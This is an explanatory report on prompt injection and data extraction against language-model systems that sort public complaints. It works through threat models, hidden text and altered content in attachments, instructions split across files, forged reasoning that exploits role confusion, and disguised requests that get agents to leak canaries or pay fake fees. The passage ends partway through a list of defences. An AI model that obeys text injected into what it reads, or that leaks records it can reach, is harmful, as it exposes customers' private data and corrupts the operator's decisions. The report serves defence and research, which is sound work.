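# Data extraction through prompt injection in language-model classification and routing systems

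## How language models sort incoming messages, and what prompt injection is

Large language models are programs, trained on very large collections of writing, that take in text and produce text. Insurers, hospitals and government offices receive more mail than their staff can read quickly, and many now use a language model to sort each message first. Software that does this is an *intake system*, which both classifies and routes messages. *Classification* means choosing one label for a message, such as "motor claim" or "urgent", from a fixed list. *Routing* means sending the message to a queue, a team or a person, usually based on that label.

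A public web form or mailbox accepts text and files from anyone. Some senders may include instructions meant for the model rather than the staff, and the model may follow them. This is *prompt injection*, text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It matters for intake systems because the model can often read things the sender has no right to see, such as other people's complaints or the organisation's customer files.

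### From the web form to the queue

A hypothetical insurer runs a complaints desk. People can submit complaints without logging in, using a web form that has a free-text field and accepts attachments. Each complaint goes into one of 16 queues (motor claims, home claims, cancelled policies and so on) and gets one of 4 priority levels. The team at the insurer that runs the system, called the operator here, gives the model past complaints with their correct labels as examples to imitate. The operator can also connect the model to customer records, but the desk works without them.

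Suppose a customer writes that a pipe burst in March and that the insurer refused the claim. She attaches two photographs and a plumber's report as a PDF. The form software stores the message, gives it a reference number and sends her an automatic receipt.

Next, the system converts attachments into a form the model can read. For a PDF, a program extracts the text in the file. For a photograph or scan, the system usually uses optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text, though some models take images directly. Ireland's tax authority already processes customers' photographs of receipts and invoices with similar technology, according to its chief technology officer, Vincent Duffy, in eolas Magazine's *How Revenue uses AI to improve the user experience*. Extraction software can also pick up text that a person wouldn't notice, such as white words on a white page,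 so the model may read more of an attachment than the employee who opens it.

The system then assembles the *context*, which is everything the model reads for one decision. At the insurer it might run in this order:

- the operator's instructions, with a description of each queue and priority level and the required form of the answer
- a handful of past complaints with their labels, often the ones most similar to the new complaint
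- any customer records the system has fetched
- the new complaint and the text of its attachments

The operator can put headings or markers between these parts, but the model receives them all as one long piece of text. A stranger's complaint therefore sits a few lines below excerpts from other customers' complaints.

The model uses this to choose one of 16 queues and one of 4 priority levels, so there are 64 possible answers. Ordinary software reads the answer, moves the complaint into the queue, sets a deadline and perhaps sends the customer a note with the team's name. A person in that team then picks up the case.

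### A label, or an agent with tools

In this version of the desk, the model only returns a label. The operator's code determines beforehand what kinds of data enter the context and what happens to the answer, and a careful operator has it discard any answer not on the list. The complainant's wording may affect which similar complaints the system picks as examples, but it cannot make the model open a customer's file.

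An *agent* can do more than assign a label, because the operator gives the model tools, which are functions it can call by writing out a request, such as searching the customer database or sending an email. The software runs the request, adds the result to the context and lets the model continue, for as many rounds as the job takes. In the burst pipe case, the model might read a policy number in the complaint, look up the matching record, find the earlier refusal, route the case to home claims and write the customer a reply that mentions the history of her claim. This serves her better than a label alone would, but the text of a complaint now influences which records the model opens, what it writes and to whom. The model's database searches also run with the desk's access rights, which are much wider than the complainant's.

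Some designs fall in between. For example, a classifier may have no tools but return a label and a sentence of explanation for the staff. Because that sentence is free text, it could contain anything from the context.

### Taxpayers' enquiries in Ireland

Revenue, the Irish tax and customs authority, has published accuracy figures for a label-only system. Its online contact service, MyEnquiries, used to make taxpayers categorise their own questions. The form described in Revenue's *Tax and Duty Manual Part 37-00-36B* (2022) has two category fields alongside the free text and attachments. Ross (2025) reports in *The tAIxman*, citing remarks by revenue commissioner Ruth Kennedy, that the agency later replaced its drop-down menu with a free-text box and let AI choose the department.

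According to Revenue's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), taxpayers picked the right category 70% of the time, and automatic classification raised this to 97%. Enquiries also reached the right specialists more than 24 hours sooner on average. Other figures from the agency differ somewhat. Kennedy put the new accuracy at 98%, while Duffy told eolas Magazine that customers had used the portal correctly 45 to 65% of the time and that the rate is now 94 to 97%. The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than the current accuracy, on which the figures roughly agree. The annual report gives no sample size or description of the test.

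The annual report also does not make clear that the classifier is a large language model, since Revenue uses the phrase "AI and natural language processing", which could cover older techniques. However, the Irish Department of Public Expenditure's *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* (2025) states that Revenue uses large language models to route taxpayer queries, and Kennedy describes the same use in eolas Magazine's *Transforming the delivery of services with AI*.

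Revenue's *Service Delivery Report Q4 2025* records 604,301 enquiries for the last three months of 2025. A 3% error rate would affect about 18,000 of them. Most of these errors would probably only cause delays, because Revenue requires case workers to review the output of all its AI processes before taking further action.

The Irish case is of limited use for judging security. Revenue's *MyEnquiries* manual explains that taxpayers reach the service through their accounts, so its senders are not *outside submitters*, meaning attackers who can send free text and attachments but have no account or other access. The insurer's open form is more exposed. The 97% figure also comes from sorting enquiries that were presumably honest, and a system could reach it while being easy to manipulate with hostile text. The agency's plans may matter more in the long run. In the remarks that Ross reports, Kennedy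 said she would ultimately like AI to deal with 98% of queries. Duffy insists that a human must work each case afterwards and that AI will not make automatic decisions about taxpayers. These positions are compatible, but a system that answers questions about someone's tax affairs would probably need access to records that a sorting system can do without.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

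Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* that prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's form entry straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL in the surname field, and the database will run it. Prompt injection also mixes untrusted text with commands, but the text can be plain English and is read by a language model.

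Programmers have precise rules for preventing SQL injection. There are no such rules for prompt injection, and no fix that works every time, according to *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a security researcher's collection of attacks on products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others.

Researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 model and reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside posted a widely shared demonstration on Twitter and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack, though Rossi and colleagues note competing claims about who discovered it and who coined the term. Most of the early examples came from people typing into a chat window. When Microsoft released Bing Chat in early 2023, for example, a user got it to disclose its hidden instructions and its internal name, Sydney. In this kind of attack,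 called *direct* prompt injection, the attacker enters the instructions and reads the answer.

In *indirect* prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker leaves instructions in a web page, an email or a document for someone else's model to read. Rossi and colleagues give a harmless example in which a web page contains a request to reply only in emojis, written in white text on a white background. A visitor who asks Bing Chat about the page gets emojis without knowing why. The attacker is not part of that conversation and does not see the reply.

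A stranger's complaint to the insurer resembles both direct and indirect injection. As in a direct attack, the complainant writes straight into the model's input. The complainant can also count on the model reading the text, because the desk exists to read complaints, whereas an attacker who plants a web page has to hope that a model visits it. In other respects the complaint is much closer to an indirect attack, because the complainant is not the model's user. The operator has set the task, the complaint arrives as material to sort, and the answer goes to the insurer's software and staff. The attacker may see nothing except the automatic receipt.

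This affects how far experiments on other systems apply to sorting systems. An attacker can read the secret when a chatbot prints it on the screen, but a complainant usually cannot see the model's output. Success against a chatbot therefore does not show that a system that hides its output from the sender would leak. Experiments that plant hostile text in a web page, if anything, understate how easily a complainant can get such text to the model.

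### Three kinds of damage

Security specialists usually group the properties worth protecting under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Rehberger shows that prompt injection can damage each of them.

Integrity means that nobody changes information improperly. A customer who gets a routine complaint marked "urgent" damages the integrity of the queue without learning anything secret, and another customer with a real emergency waits longer as a result.

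Availability means that the service is there when people need it. Someone can harm availability without any special wording by flooding the desk with thousands of long submissions overnight. Prompt injection can harm it less noticeably. Rehberger describes an email whose text made Microsoft's Copilot assistant refuse to summarise it. A complaint that made the sorting model refuse in the same way would not go through the normal process.

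Confidentiality means that private information stays private. The insurer loses confidentiality when the complainant receives another customer's record, for instance in a reply.

Any successful injection is a failure of integrity in a loose sense, since the model has done something its operator did not ask for, but only some injections also disclose data. A study that counts how often a model follows instructions in hostile text therefore measures more than leakage. An injection that gets a complaint falsely marked as urgent would count as a success in such a study, even though it disclosed no customer records.

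### The lethal trifecta

Data theft requires a system to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his weblog. The operator's design determines how many of the three the insurer's desk has.

| Version of the desk | Private data within reach | Text from strangers | Way out to the complainant |
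|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no examples | The operator's instructions | Yes | The label, if the complainant can learn it |
| Label only, past complaints as examples | Other customers' complaints | Yes | The label, if the complainant can learn it |
| Agent with customer records and email | Any record the desk can open | Yes | Free text in a reply, and anything else the tools can send |

The agent has all three. Researchers demonstrated the danger in the 2025 ForcedLeak attack, which Willison summarises, by getting hostile text into a Salesforce agent through a public web form.

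Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. An intake system has fewer options than most software because it must accept text from strangers. Its operator can still reduce the private data or block the route by which data could leave, which Willison considers generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect the accuracy of a response in this mode. A similar restriction at the insurer would help keep customer records from leaking, but a complainant could still use injected text to move a complaint up the queue.

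Some people doubt that combining the three still leaves a system open to attack. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in Claude Code, a programming agent. An Anthropic employee suggested on Twitter that "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been a good title. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that uses a malicious software package, and said he did not see how the defence could stop it.

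Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. They probably were not, since they covered only 72 scenarios. The test also involved programming work rather than handling messages from the public. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in application security because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. That seems a fair standard for a complaints form, where an attacker can try again by submitting another complaint.

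## What the outside attacker is assumed to be able to do

Whether a complaint can get customer data out of the insurer's desk depends partly on who sends it. Someone who can send 200 complaints and read the replies is in a much stronger position than a stranger who can send only one and gets no reply. Researchers therefore state their assumptions about the attacker in a *threat model* before they run a test. For an outside submitter, it must specify what the person can send, what they know about the system, what they see afterwards, whether they can revise and resend the text, and whether an employee must act before the model reads it.

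### What the attacker can send, know and see

In most published threat models, the attacker controls some text and nothing else. In *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, the attacker can write content that the model reads through its tools, but cannot change the operator's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions or the model's text-generation settings. A complainant using the insurer's form has the same limits. The entry points for hostile text in *LivePI* (2026), a set of standard tests for agents, include emails, group chats, files, web pages and code repositories, while the insurer's form has only a text field and attachments.

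What an attacker can do may also depend on how much text they can submit. When the security company Gray Swan tested a model for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it used only entry points that any outsider could plausibly reach and that could hold text of any length. Such a test could overstate what a complainant can do through a web form that, for example, cuts off text at 2,000 characters. It probably doesn't overstate what they can do with an attachment such as a PDF, which can run to hundreds of pages, unless the operator limits how much of it reaches the model.

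An attacker may know which model the desk uses, the wording of the operator's instructions, the list of labels or the names of the tools. An attacker who knows the labels can aim for a particular queue, and one who knows the tools can ask for a search that the software can run. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), attacks that extract data tend to work better when the attacker starts with specific information. For example, a complainant who has another customer's name and policy number can ask for that customer's record.

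Threat models are often vague about what the attacker sees after the attack. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes an "exploratory" attacker who sends new inputs to a finished classifier and can "possibly" observe its decisions. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), an attack can succeed by making the model reveal a *canary*, a unique fake secret that testers plant in a system to detect leaks. The definition does not require the attacker to see the canary, so the insurer's model could fail this test by copying it into an internal note that never leaves the company.

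Researchers also disagree about whether to let the attacker revise the text. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) uses a fixed attacker, who chooses the text before seeing any output and never changes it. *AutoPI* (2026) uses an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and revises the attack after seeing results. It reports success as a function of the number of attempts, and argues that a fixed collection of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, while a real attacker has no reason to stick to them.

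Finally, many attacks depend on someone else's action. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) calls its attacks passive because the attacker plants content without controlling whether or when an agent reads it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) deals with systems that search a collection of documents when a user asks a question, and much of the attacker's work is getting a single planted document into the results. A complainant faces neither problem, and the model can read the complaint without an employee opening it first. Retrieval matters only if the complainant wants an old complaint to influence later decisions, for example as one of the labelled examples the model sees.

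### Two ways to classify attackers

NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The possible goals are to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, or to achieve "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions on what a model may produce. NIST uses "privacy" for what security specialists usually call confidentiality.

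The capabilities are control of training data, control of the model, *query access* (sending inputs to the model) and *resource control* (changing documents or web pages that the model will read). NIST associates direct prompt injection with query access and indirect prompt injection with resource control. A complaint doesn't fit neatly into either capability or either type of injection. NIST allows query access to vary in how much output it returns, so a form that sends no reply could count as very limited query access.

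NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and grey-box attackers are in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Analysts study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies each threat by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The attacker's position is external, semi-trusted (such as a malicious user with legitimate access) or inside the supply chain. The attack is either one-shot or a sustained campaign. The survey labels indirect prompt injection as external, black-box, aimed at integrity, and either one-shot or persistent. For an attacker trying to steal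 records through the insurer's form, the goal label would have to change to confidentiality.

The least informed attacker on Chu's scale is the black-box attacker, who can observe only inputs and outputs. The scale therefore omits weaker attackers who can't see the output, such as a complainant who receives only a receipt.

The persistence label is useful because a single message can have a lasting effect. In Chu's hypothetical case, a help-desk agent reads a PDF receipt containing tiny text about approving one customer's future refunds. The agent saves this to its long-term memory, and six weeks later it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The records of each session look routine. The insurer's desk has no such memory, but adding one would give a one-time submitter some of the advantages of a persistent attacker.

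### Three attackers at the complaints desk

The table applies these distinctions to the insurer. The informed attacker is someone who has worked with the same product or obtained the operator's documentation.

| | Blind attacker | Probing attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | One | Many | Many |
| Knowledge at the start | A model probably reads complaints | A model probably reads complaints | The model, instructions, labels, tools and defences |
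| What comes back | A receipt sent before the model reads anything | A reply naming the team, or an email written by the agent | A reply naming the team, or an email written by the agent |
| Revision | None | Trial and error on the live form | Rehearsal on a private copy, then the live form |
| Suitable test | Fixed hostile complaints, each sent once | An adaptive attacker who sees only the replies, with a stated number of attempts | An adaptive attacker with the replies and the full design |

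If the desk returns only a label, the operator can reasonably conclude that the blind attacker learns nothing, even when the injection works, because the label stays inside the company. The probing attacker, however, can infer the label from the team's name in the reply. One label carries little information, but the probing attacker can collect many.

An agent with an email tool is less safe against the blind attacker than the table suggests. A successful injection could make the agent email an address in the complaint, and the attacker would then see output that the normal process never sends. The attacker still has to write an injection that works the first time, without knowing what tools the agent has.

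A single-attempt success rate can badly underestimate a probing attacker, who can try many times. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These were programming tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to a complaints desk.

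The difference between a probing attacker and an informed one matters most for defences that rely on secrecy. A filter that blocks suspicious phrases may stop an attacker who has to guess what it looks for, but an informed attacker can test text against their own copy of the filter and submit only what passes. Keeping data out of the model's reach works equally well against all three types of attacker. If the context contains no customer records and the model has no tool to fetch them, knowing the design does not help anyone extract them.

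### Black box, no output, one attempt

A stranger using a web form may know more about the system, see more of its output and get more attempts than operators expect, so it is risky to plan only for the blind attacker.

An attacker can learn about a black-box system by probing it. Replies that name the responsible team gradually reveal the list of queues, and many organisations already publish a list of their departments. If the desk runs on a commercial product, an attacker may be able to open a trial account, read the manual and practise there. Without access to the product, an attacker can still develop a text on one model and try it on another. NIST reports that attacks often transfer between models, and that openly downloadable models make this easier. Public bodies may also disclose what they use as a matter of policy, as the Irish government did in Revenue's case.

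The assumption that the attacker sees no output depends on which messages the operator sends and when. The insurer's automatic receipt reveals nothing about the model's decision because it goes out before the model reads the complaint. A later note that names the team reveals part of the decision, and a phone call from the motor claims department might too. Response times could reveal something about the priority level if urgent complaints get an answer the same day. To claim that complainants see no output, an operator would have to check every message that follows a submission, including those staff write by hand.

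The attacker can make many attempts, because a free and anonymous form lets one person send any number of complaints under different names. NIST lists query limits and identity checks among the possible countermeasures, but warns that usage restrictions can get in the way of legitimate use. This is a serious drawback for a complaints desk, which has to accept messages from people who are upset, in a hurry or unwilling to register. A daily limit per internet address would slow down a casual attacker, but someone with many addresses could get around it.

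### Should the operator assume that the attacker knows the design?

Narisetty and colleagues say the standard attacker in research on agents controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the system's design and defences, and adapts to them. This attacker cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. Cryptographers have similarly long required a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

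The best evidence for this approach comes from defences that researchers had tested against weaker attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though most had reported attack success rates near zero. NIST describes the same pattern in older research on image and spam classifiers. Another reason is that an operator can't find out what a particular attacker knows, and a former employee or a leaked manual could reveal the design without anyone noticing.

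Few real attackers may be this capable, in which case the assumption overstates ordinary risk. NIST summarises a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector could not classify with confidence and identified 100 as deliberate attempts to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

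Knowing the design doesn't always help the attacker, either. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that restricts which tool calls an agent may make. It reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack template, so a more determined attacker might do better.

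The objection is right about frequency. An insurer would forecast next year's incidents poorly if it assumed that every complainant was an expert. But it has to decide which records the model can reach before it knows who will attack, and it cannot take back a leaked customer file. It seems better to assume an informed attacker when making that decision, particularly since unskilled people can buy tools that skilled people have made.

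### What criminals were doing in 2026

*Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes criminal forums where sellers offer programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. One sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, found nothing wrong with it. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would necessarily act on the instruction, because of where it sits in the file. Even so, these programs are well suited to attacking a complaints desk, which receives emails and PDFs from the public.

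Bitsight, another security company, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting models to tools rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The figure combines all three topics, so it doesn't show how much of the increase concerned injection.

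There is less evidence of actual use. Google searched for typical injection phrases in an archive of the public web that holds 2 to 3 billion pages per monthly snapshot. A model and then human reviewers checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or instructions about how AI should treat the site. Only a few tried to steal data, and these were crude. The malicious category, however, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites, including one that asked for a secret access key, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports. Neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites pointed to organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect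 prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

Even an attack that is live on the web may have no victims. Zscaler found two websites with hidden instructions, one of which told AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's own isolated test, 4 of 26 models made the payment. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's wallet had received some money but never the amount the site requested, so there is no confirmed case of an agent paying outside that test.

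In the real attack most similar to one on an intake system, a scam page contained hidden text meant to make an automated advertisement reviewer approve it. Proofpoint credits the discovery to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. Like the insurer's model, the reviewer had to judge material from strangers, but the attacker wanted a favourable decision rather than data.

Researchers have taken prompt injection much further than criminals appear to have. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Rehberger published a report every day in August 2025 on vulnerable AI products, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Such demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not that anyone is using it. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to prompt injection because deceiving people still works so well.

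Google and Forcepoint searched websites because anyone can read those. A hostile complaint goes into a private database that outside researchers cannot search, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often people have attacked intake systems this way. Operators could learn more by searching their own stored submissions for hidden text and instructions addressed to a model.

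## How submitted text and attachments come to be followed as instructions

Software splits the whole context, from the operator's instructions to the complaint, into a single sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) before the model reads it. Developers insert markers called *role tags* to show where each passage comes from. A system tag introduces the operator's instructions, a user tag introduces a message from the person using the model, and a tool tag introduces outside material such as a web page. Developers train models to give system text the most authority and to treat tool text only as information. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and the model still has to infer from meaning and context whether a passage is an instruction or data, as Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*.

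This is difficult at the insurer even without an attacker. Complaints often contain requests, such as "please call me before Friday" or "pass this to your manager". The model should use them to choose a queue without carrying them out. An operator building a simple classifier could also easily put complaints under the user tag, which would give a stranger's text more authority than a web page would have.

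### The parts of a contaminated complaint

Choudhary and colleagues use a notation that is common in this research. A task consists of an instruction $s$, some data $x$ and a desired output $y$. The subscript $t$ marks the operator's task (the "target") and $e$ marks the attacker's. The contaminated data, $x_c$, are then

$$x_c = x_t \,\|\, z \,\|\, s_e \,\|\, x_e$$

where the double bars mean that one text follows directly after another. In a hostile version of the burst pipe complaint, the parts might be:

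- $x_t$, the genuine data: the account of the pipe and the refused claim
- $z$, the separator: text that makes a new task seem to begin, for example by suggesting that the sorting is finished (it can also be empty)
- $s_e$, the injected instruction: a request to copy another customer's complaint into the answer
- $x_e$, the injected data: a detail that the request needs, such as that customer's name

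Normally the model $f$ receives $s_t \,\|\, x_t$ and returns $y_t$, for example "home claims, normal priority". The attack works if $f(s_t \,\|\, x_c) = y_e$, the output the attacker wants. A complainant writes the whole submission, so they could leave out $x_t$, but including a believable story about a pipe gives staff less reason to be suspicious.

The other customer's complaint is among the labelled examples in the operator's part of the context. It does not appear in any of the four parts because the attacker doesn't have it. Choudhary and colleagues describe the output as the result of following $s_e$ with the entire prompt $s_t \,\|\, x_c$ as context. An injected instruction can therefore refer to text that the attacker has never seen.

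Attackers can write separators by hand or have a program revise them until the model's output gets close to $y_e$. One such method, PLeak, optimises the whole submission to make the model return the operator's instructions, so that $y_e = s_t$.

### Role confusion

Role tags should help the model ignore $s_e$, but they often don't. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why. They put identical passages of web text under each of five role tags and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the numbers a model computes for each token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

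They then applied the probe to real conversations in four openly available models. When they put users' messages under a tool tag, the probe still gave a 76 to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The way the text was written affected the probe's estimates much more than its tag did.

The paper's main attack exploits the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The attacker adds forged reasoning in the model's style, and the model tends to treat it as its own and act on it. In one experiment, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. The instruction alone worked 0 to 2% of the time on most models and 26% on one. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56 to 70% of the time.

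In a separate test of 313 harmful chat requests on six models, forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0 to 4% for ordinary methods. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

To connect these success rates with the internal measurements, Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a file, using the same command with different introductions. Success rose from 2% in the group where the probe scored the command as least like user text to 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like it. The relationship is strong, but a different introduction may also affect the model in ways unrelated to roles. The largest model they probed had about 120 billion parameters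 (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the finding may not hold for the largest commercial models.

The probe also showed that operator text registers less strongly as system text the further it is from the beginning. The insurer's context opens with descriptions of 16 queues, so a confidentiality rule placed after them might carry less weight than the operator expects.

### What the model reads in an attachment

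An attacker can put the injected instruction in a file instead of the text field, by one of four main routes.

| Route | Step at which it enters the context | What an employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a PDF or Office file | Text extraction | An ordinary page |
| Metadata, such as image descriptions | Text extraction, if the program includes those fields | Nothing, unless the employee opens the field |
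| Content that extraction alters | Text extraction | Different words, numbers or word order |
| Words in a photograph or scan | Optical character recognition, or the model itself if it accepts images | The words, unless they are faint or disguised |

An attacker can hide text in a document by matching its colour to the background or, as *PhantomLint* (2025) describes, by placing it under an image or outside the visible area of the page. Extraction programs may still return this text because they read the commands in the file rather than the finished page. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) identified 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page, including some that use no hidden text. Each method worked on at least one of the 16 PDF programs they tested. Seven commercial AI services were each vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the methods,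 counting a method as successful if it worked at least once in ten attempts.

Office files can also contain text that software reads but a person would not see in the normal view. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten extraction programs and found 19 places where at least one of them read such text. Many legitimate files contain it too. In Li's sample of real documents, 7% of Word files had hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes, so an insurer that rejected every such file would turn away genuine customers.

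**Metadata.** Whether metadata reaches the model depends heavily on the program that extracts the text. The popular extractor markitdown returns image descriptions and the names of shapes on a slide, neither of which appears on the slide. PDFs can contain replacement text for screen readers. In Liu and Ming's tests, five of the ten programs that both display and extract PDFs returned this text, but none of the six that only prepare text for other software did. Comments in the code of a web page or HTML email can also reach a model without appearing on screen, according to *CrackedPDFs* (2026).

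**Altered content.** A PDF stores the shape of a letter separately from the character that a program should extract, so a font can display an R while the extractor returns an A. All six text-preparation programs accepted this kind of substitution. Li's spreadsheet displayed a total of $1,000 while the cell contained 1,000,000, and six of seven extractors returned the larger number. Li also reversed who owed compensation to whom in a contract clause by moving text boxes on a slide less than a pixel. A filter that looks for hidden text would find nothing in these files because every word is visible.

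Li tested five attacks on eight chat assistants and programming agents, and each system was misled by at least one. However, Li, like Liu and Ming, inserted false claims rather than instructions. Their experiments show that altered text reaches the model and affects its answers, which could be enough to send a complaint to the wrong queue. The experiments don't show that a model would follow an instruction delivered this way.

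A model can read an instruction in an image without following it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), all the models could read text placed on a photograph of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed it correctly. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that blending the words into the background hides them from people but also makes them harder for the model to read. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests one way around this, which is to hide words in a detailed texture so that they become easier to recover when software shrinks the picture. An employee who opens the original would see a different version from the one the model gets.

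Instructions in images may also escape filters that check only text, which is one reason *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compares image and text delivery. An operator could turn every document into page images so that the model and the employee see the same thing. This removes most hidden text but leaves visible instructions in place, and *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) calls the protection conditional. Liu and Ming also found that one web service appeared to use page images for short PDFs, but that hidden text reached the model again in longer ones.

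### Splitting an instruction across fields and files

A form with a text field and several attachments lets a complainant divide an instruction into pieces that look harmless on their own. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested split instructions on agents working with email, Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub. They split each instruction into two fragments with a shared label and added a cue for the agent to find and combine them. One model scored how far each attack got and another revised the wording, for up to 129 runs of the agent.

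Revised fragments surrounded by 8,000 tokens of filler text succeeded an average of 61.4% of the time across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a complete instruction revised in the same way but without filler. On the four models where splitting had helped most, fragments never worked without filler but worked 75.3% of the time with it. Unrevised fragments succeeded only 5.1% of the time across all seven models.

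Lee and colleagues also put the fragments in separate tool results, which is closer to using several files. On average, the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000, but they had to repeat each fragment three times and add an introductory hint. With the longer filler, it worked 96.3% of the time on Ministral-3-14B but never on GPT-5.6-Luna.

Some of these attacks didn't depend on combining the fragments. When the researchers removed one fragment from attacks that had worked, up to 29.3% still succeeded, depending on the model and the service.

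The insurer's software joins the text field and all attachments into one context, so an instruction split between them might still work. The filler wouldn't fit in a field limited to 2,000 characters, but it could fit in a long PDF. The main obstacle is revising the injected text, which requires running the agent many times and seeing which tools it calls. An informed attacker with a private copy of the agent could do that, but someone using only the live form probably could not.

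### The Framing Gap

Once an instruction has reached the model, small changes in wording can determine whether the model follows it. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) asked an agent to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. They put a canary in the agent's context and told the agent not to reveal it or send it anywhere except one trusted address. The agent took a single step, in which it could either send data or finish with a reply, and a dummy tool recorded anything it tried to send. Each trial used a clean page and a hostile one, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the canary with the hostile page but not with the clean one.

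Rahman and Kim first tested ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct requests, hidden text and encoded instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o-mini leaked 10% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B leaked 19.5% of the time.

The researchers then disguised the leak as a routine part of the task. In some versions, the canary appeared to be a check value or configuration setting that the request needed. In others, the attacker's address resembled the trusted one. With these disguised requests, GPT-4o leaked the canary in 40% of trials overall and in every trial of two versions. Five of the six models tested leaked far more often with the disguised requests than with the open ones.

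Success also depended on how the disguise was worded. Five paraphrases of the check-value version had success rates from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 52%. From these, Rahman and Kim calculated that an attacker who tried three of the wordings would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked.

The 96% applies to an attacker who already has an effective idea. The researchers also wrote 13 pretexts from scratch, and none of them worked in 130 trials. Putting neutral identifiers into a text that already worked succeeded 25% of the time. A working text is therefore useful to people who could not have written it, which makes the ready-made attacks that Proofpoint found on sale more worrying.

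Rahman and Kim also tested GPT-4o without the confidentiality rule. It still ignored all the openly worded attacks, and its leak rate for disguised ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is less than the difference between identical runs. The rule apparently had very little effect, and they conclude that the model mistook the disguised instruction for part of its task. This is consistent with role confusion, although they did not look inside the model.

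Three defences reduced the leak rate for disguised requests to zero:

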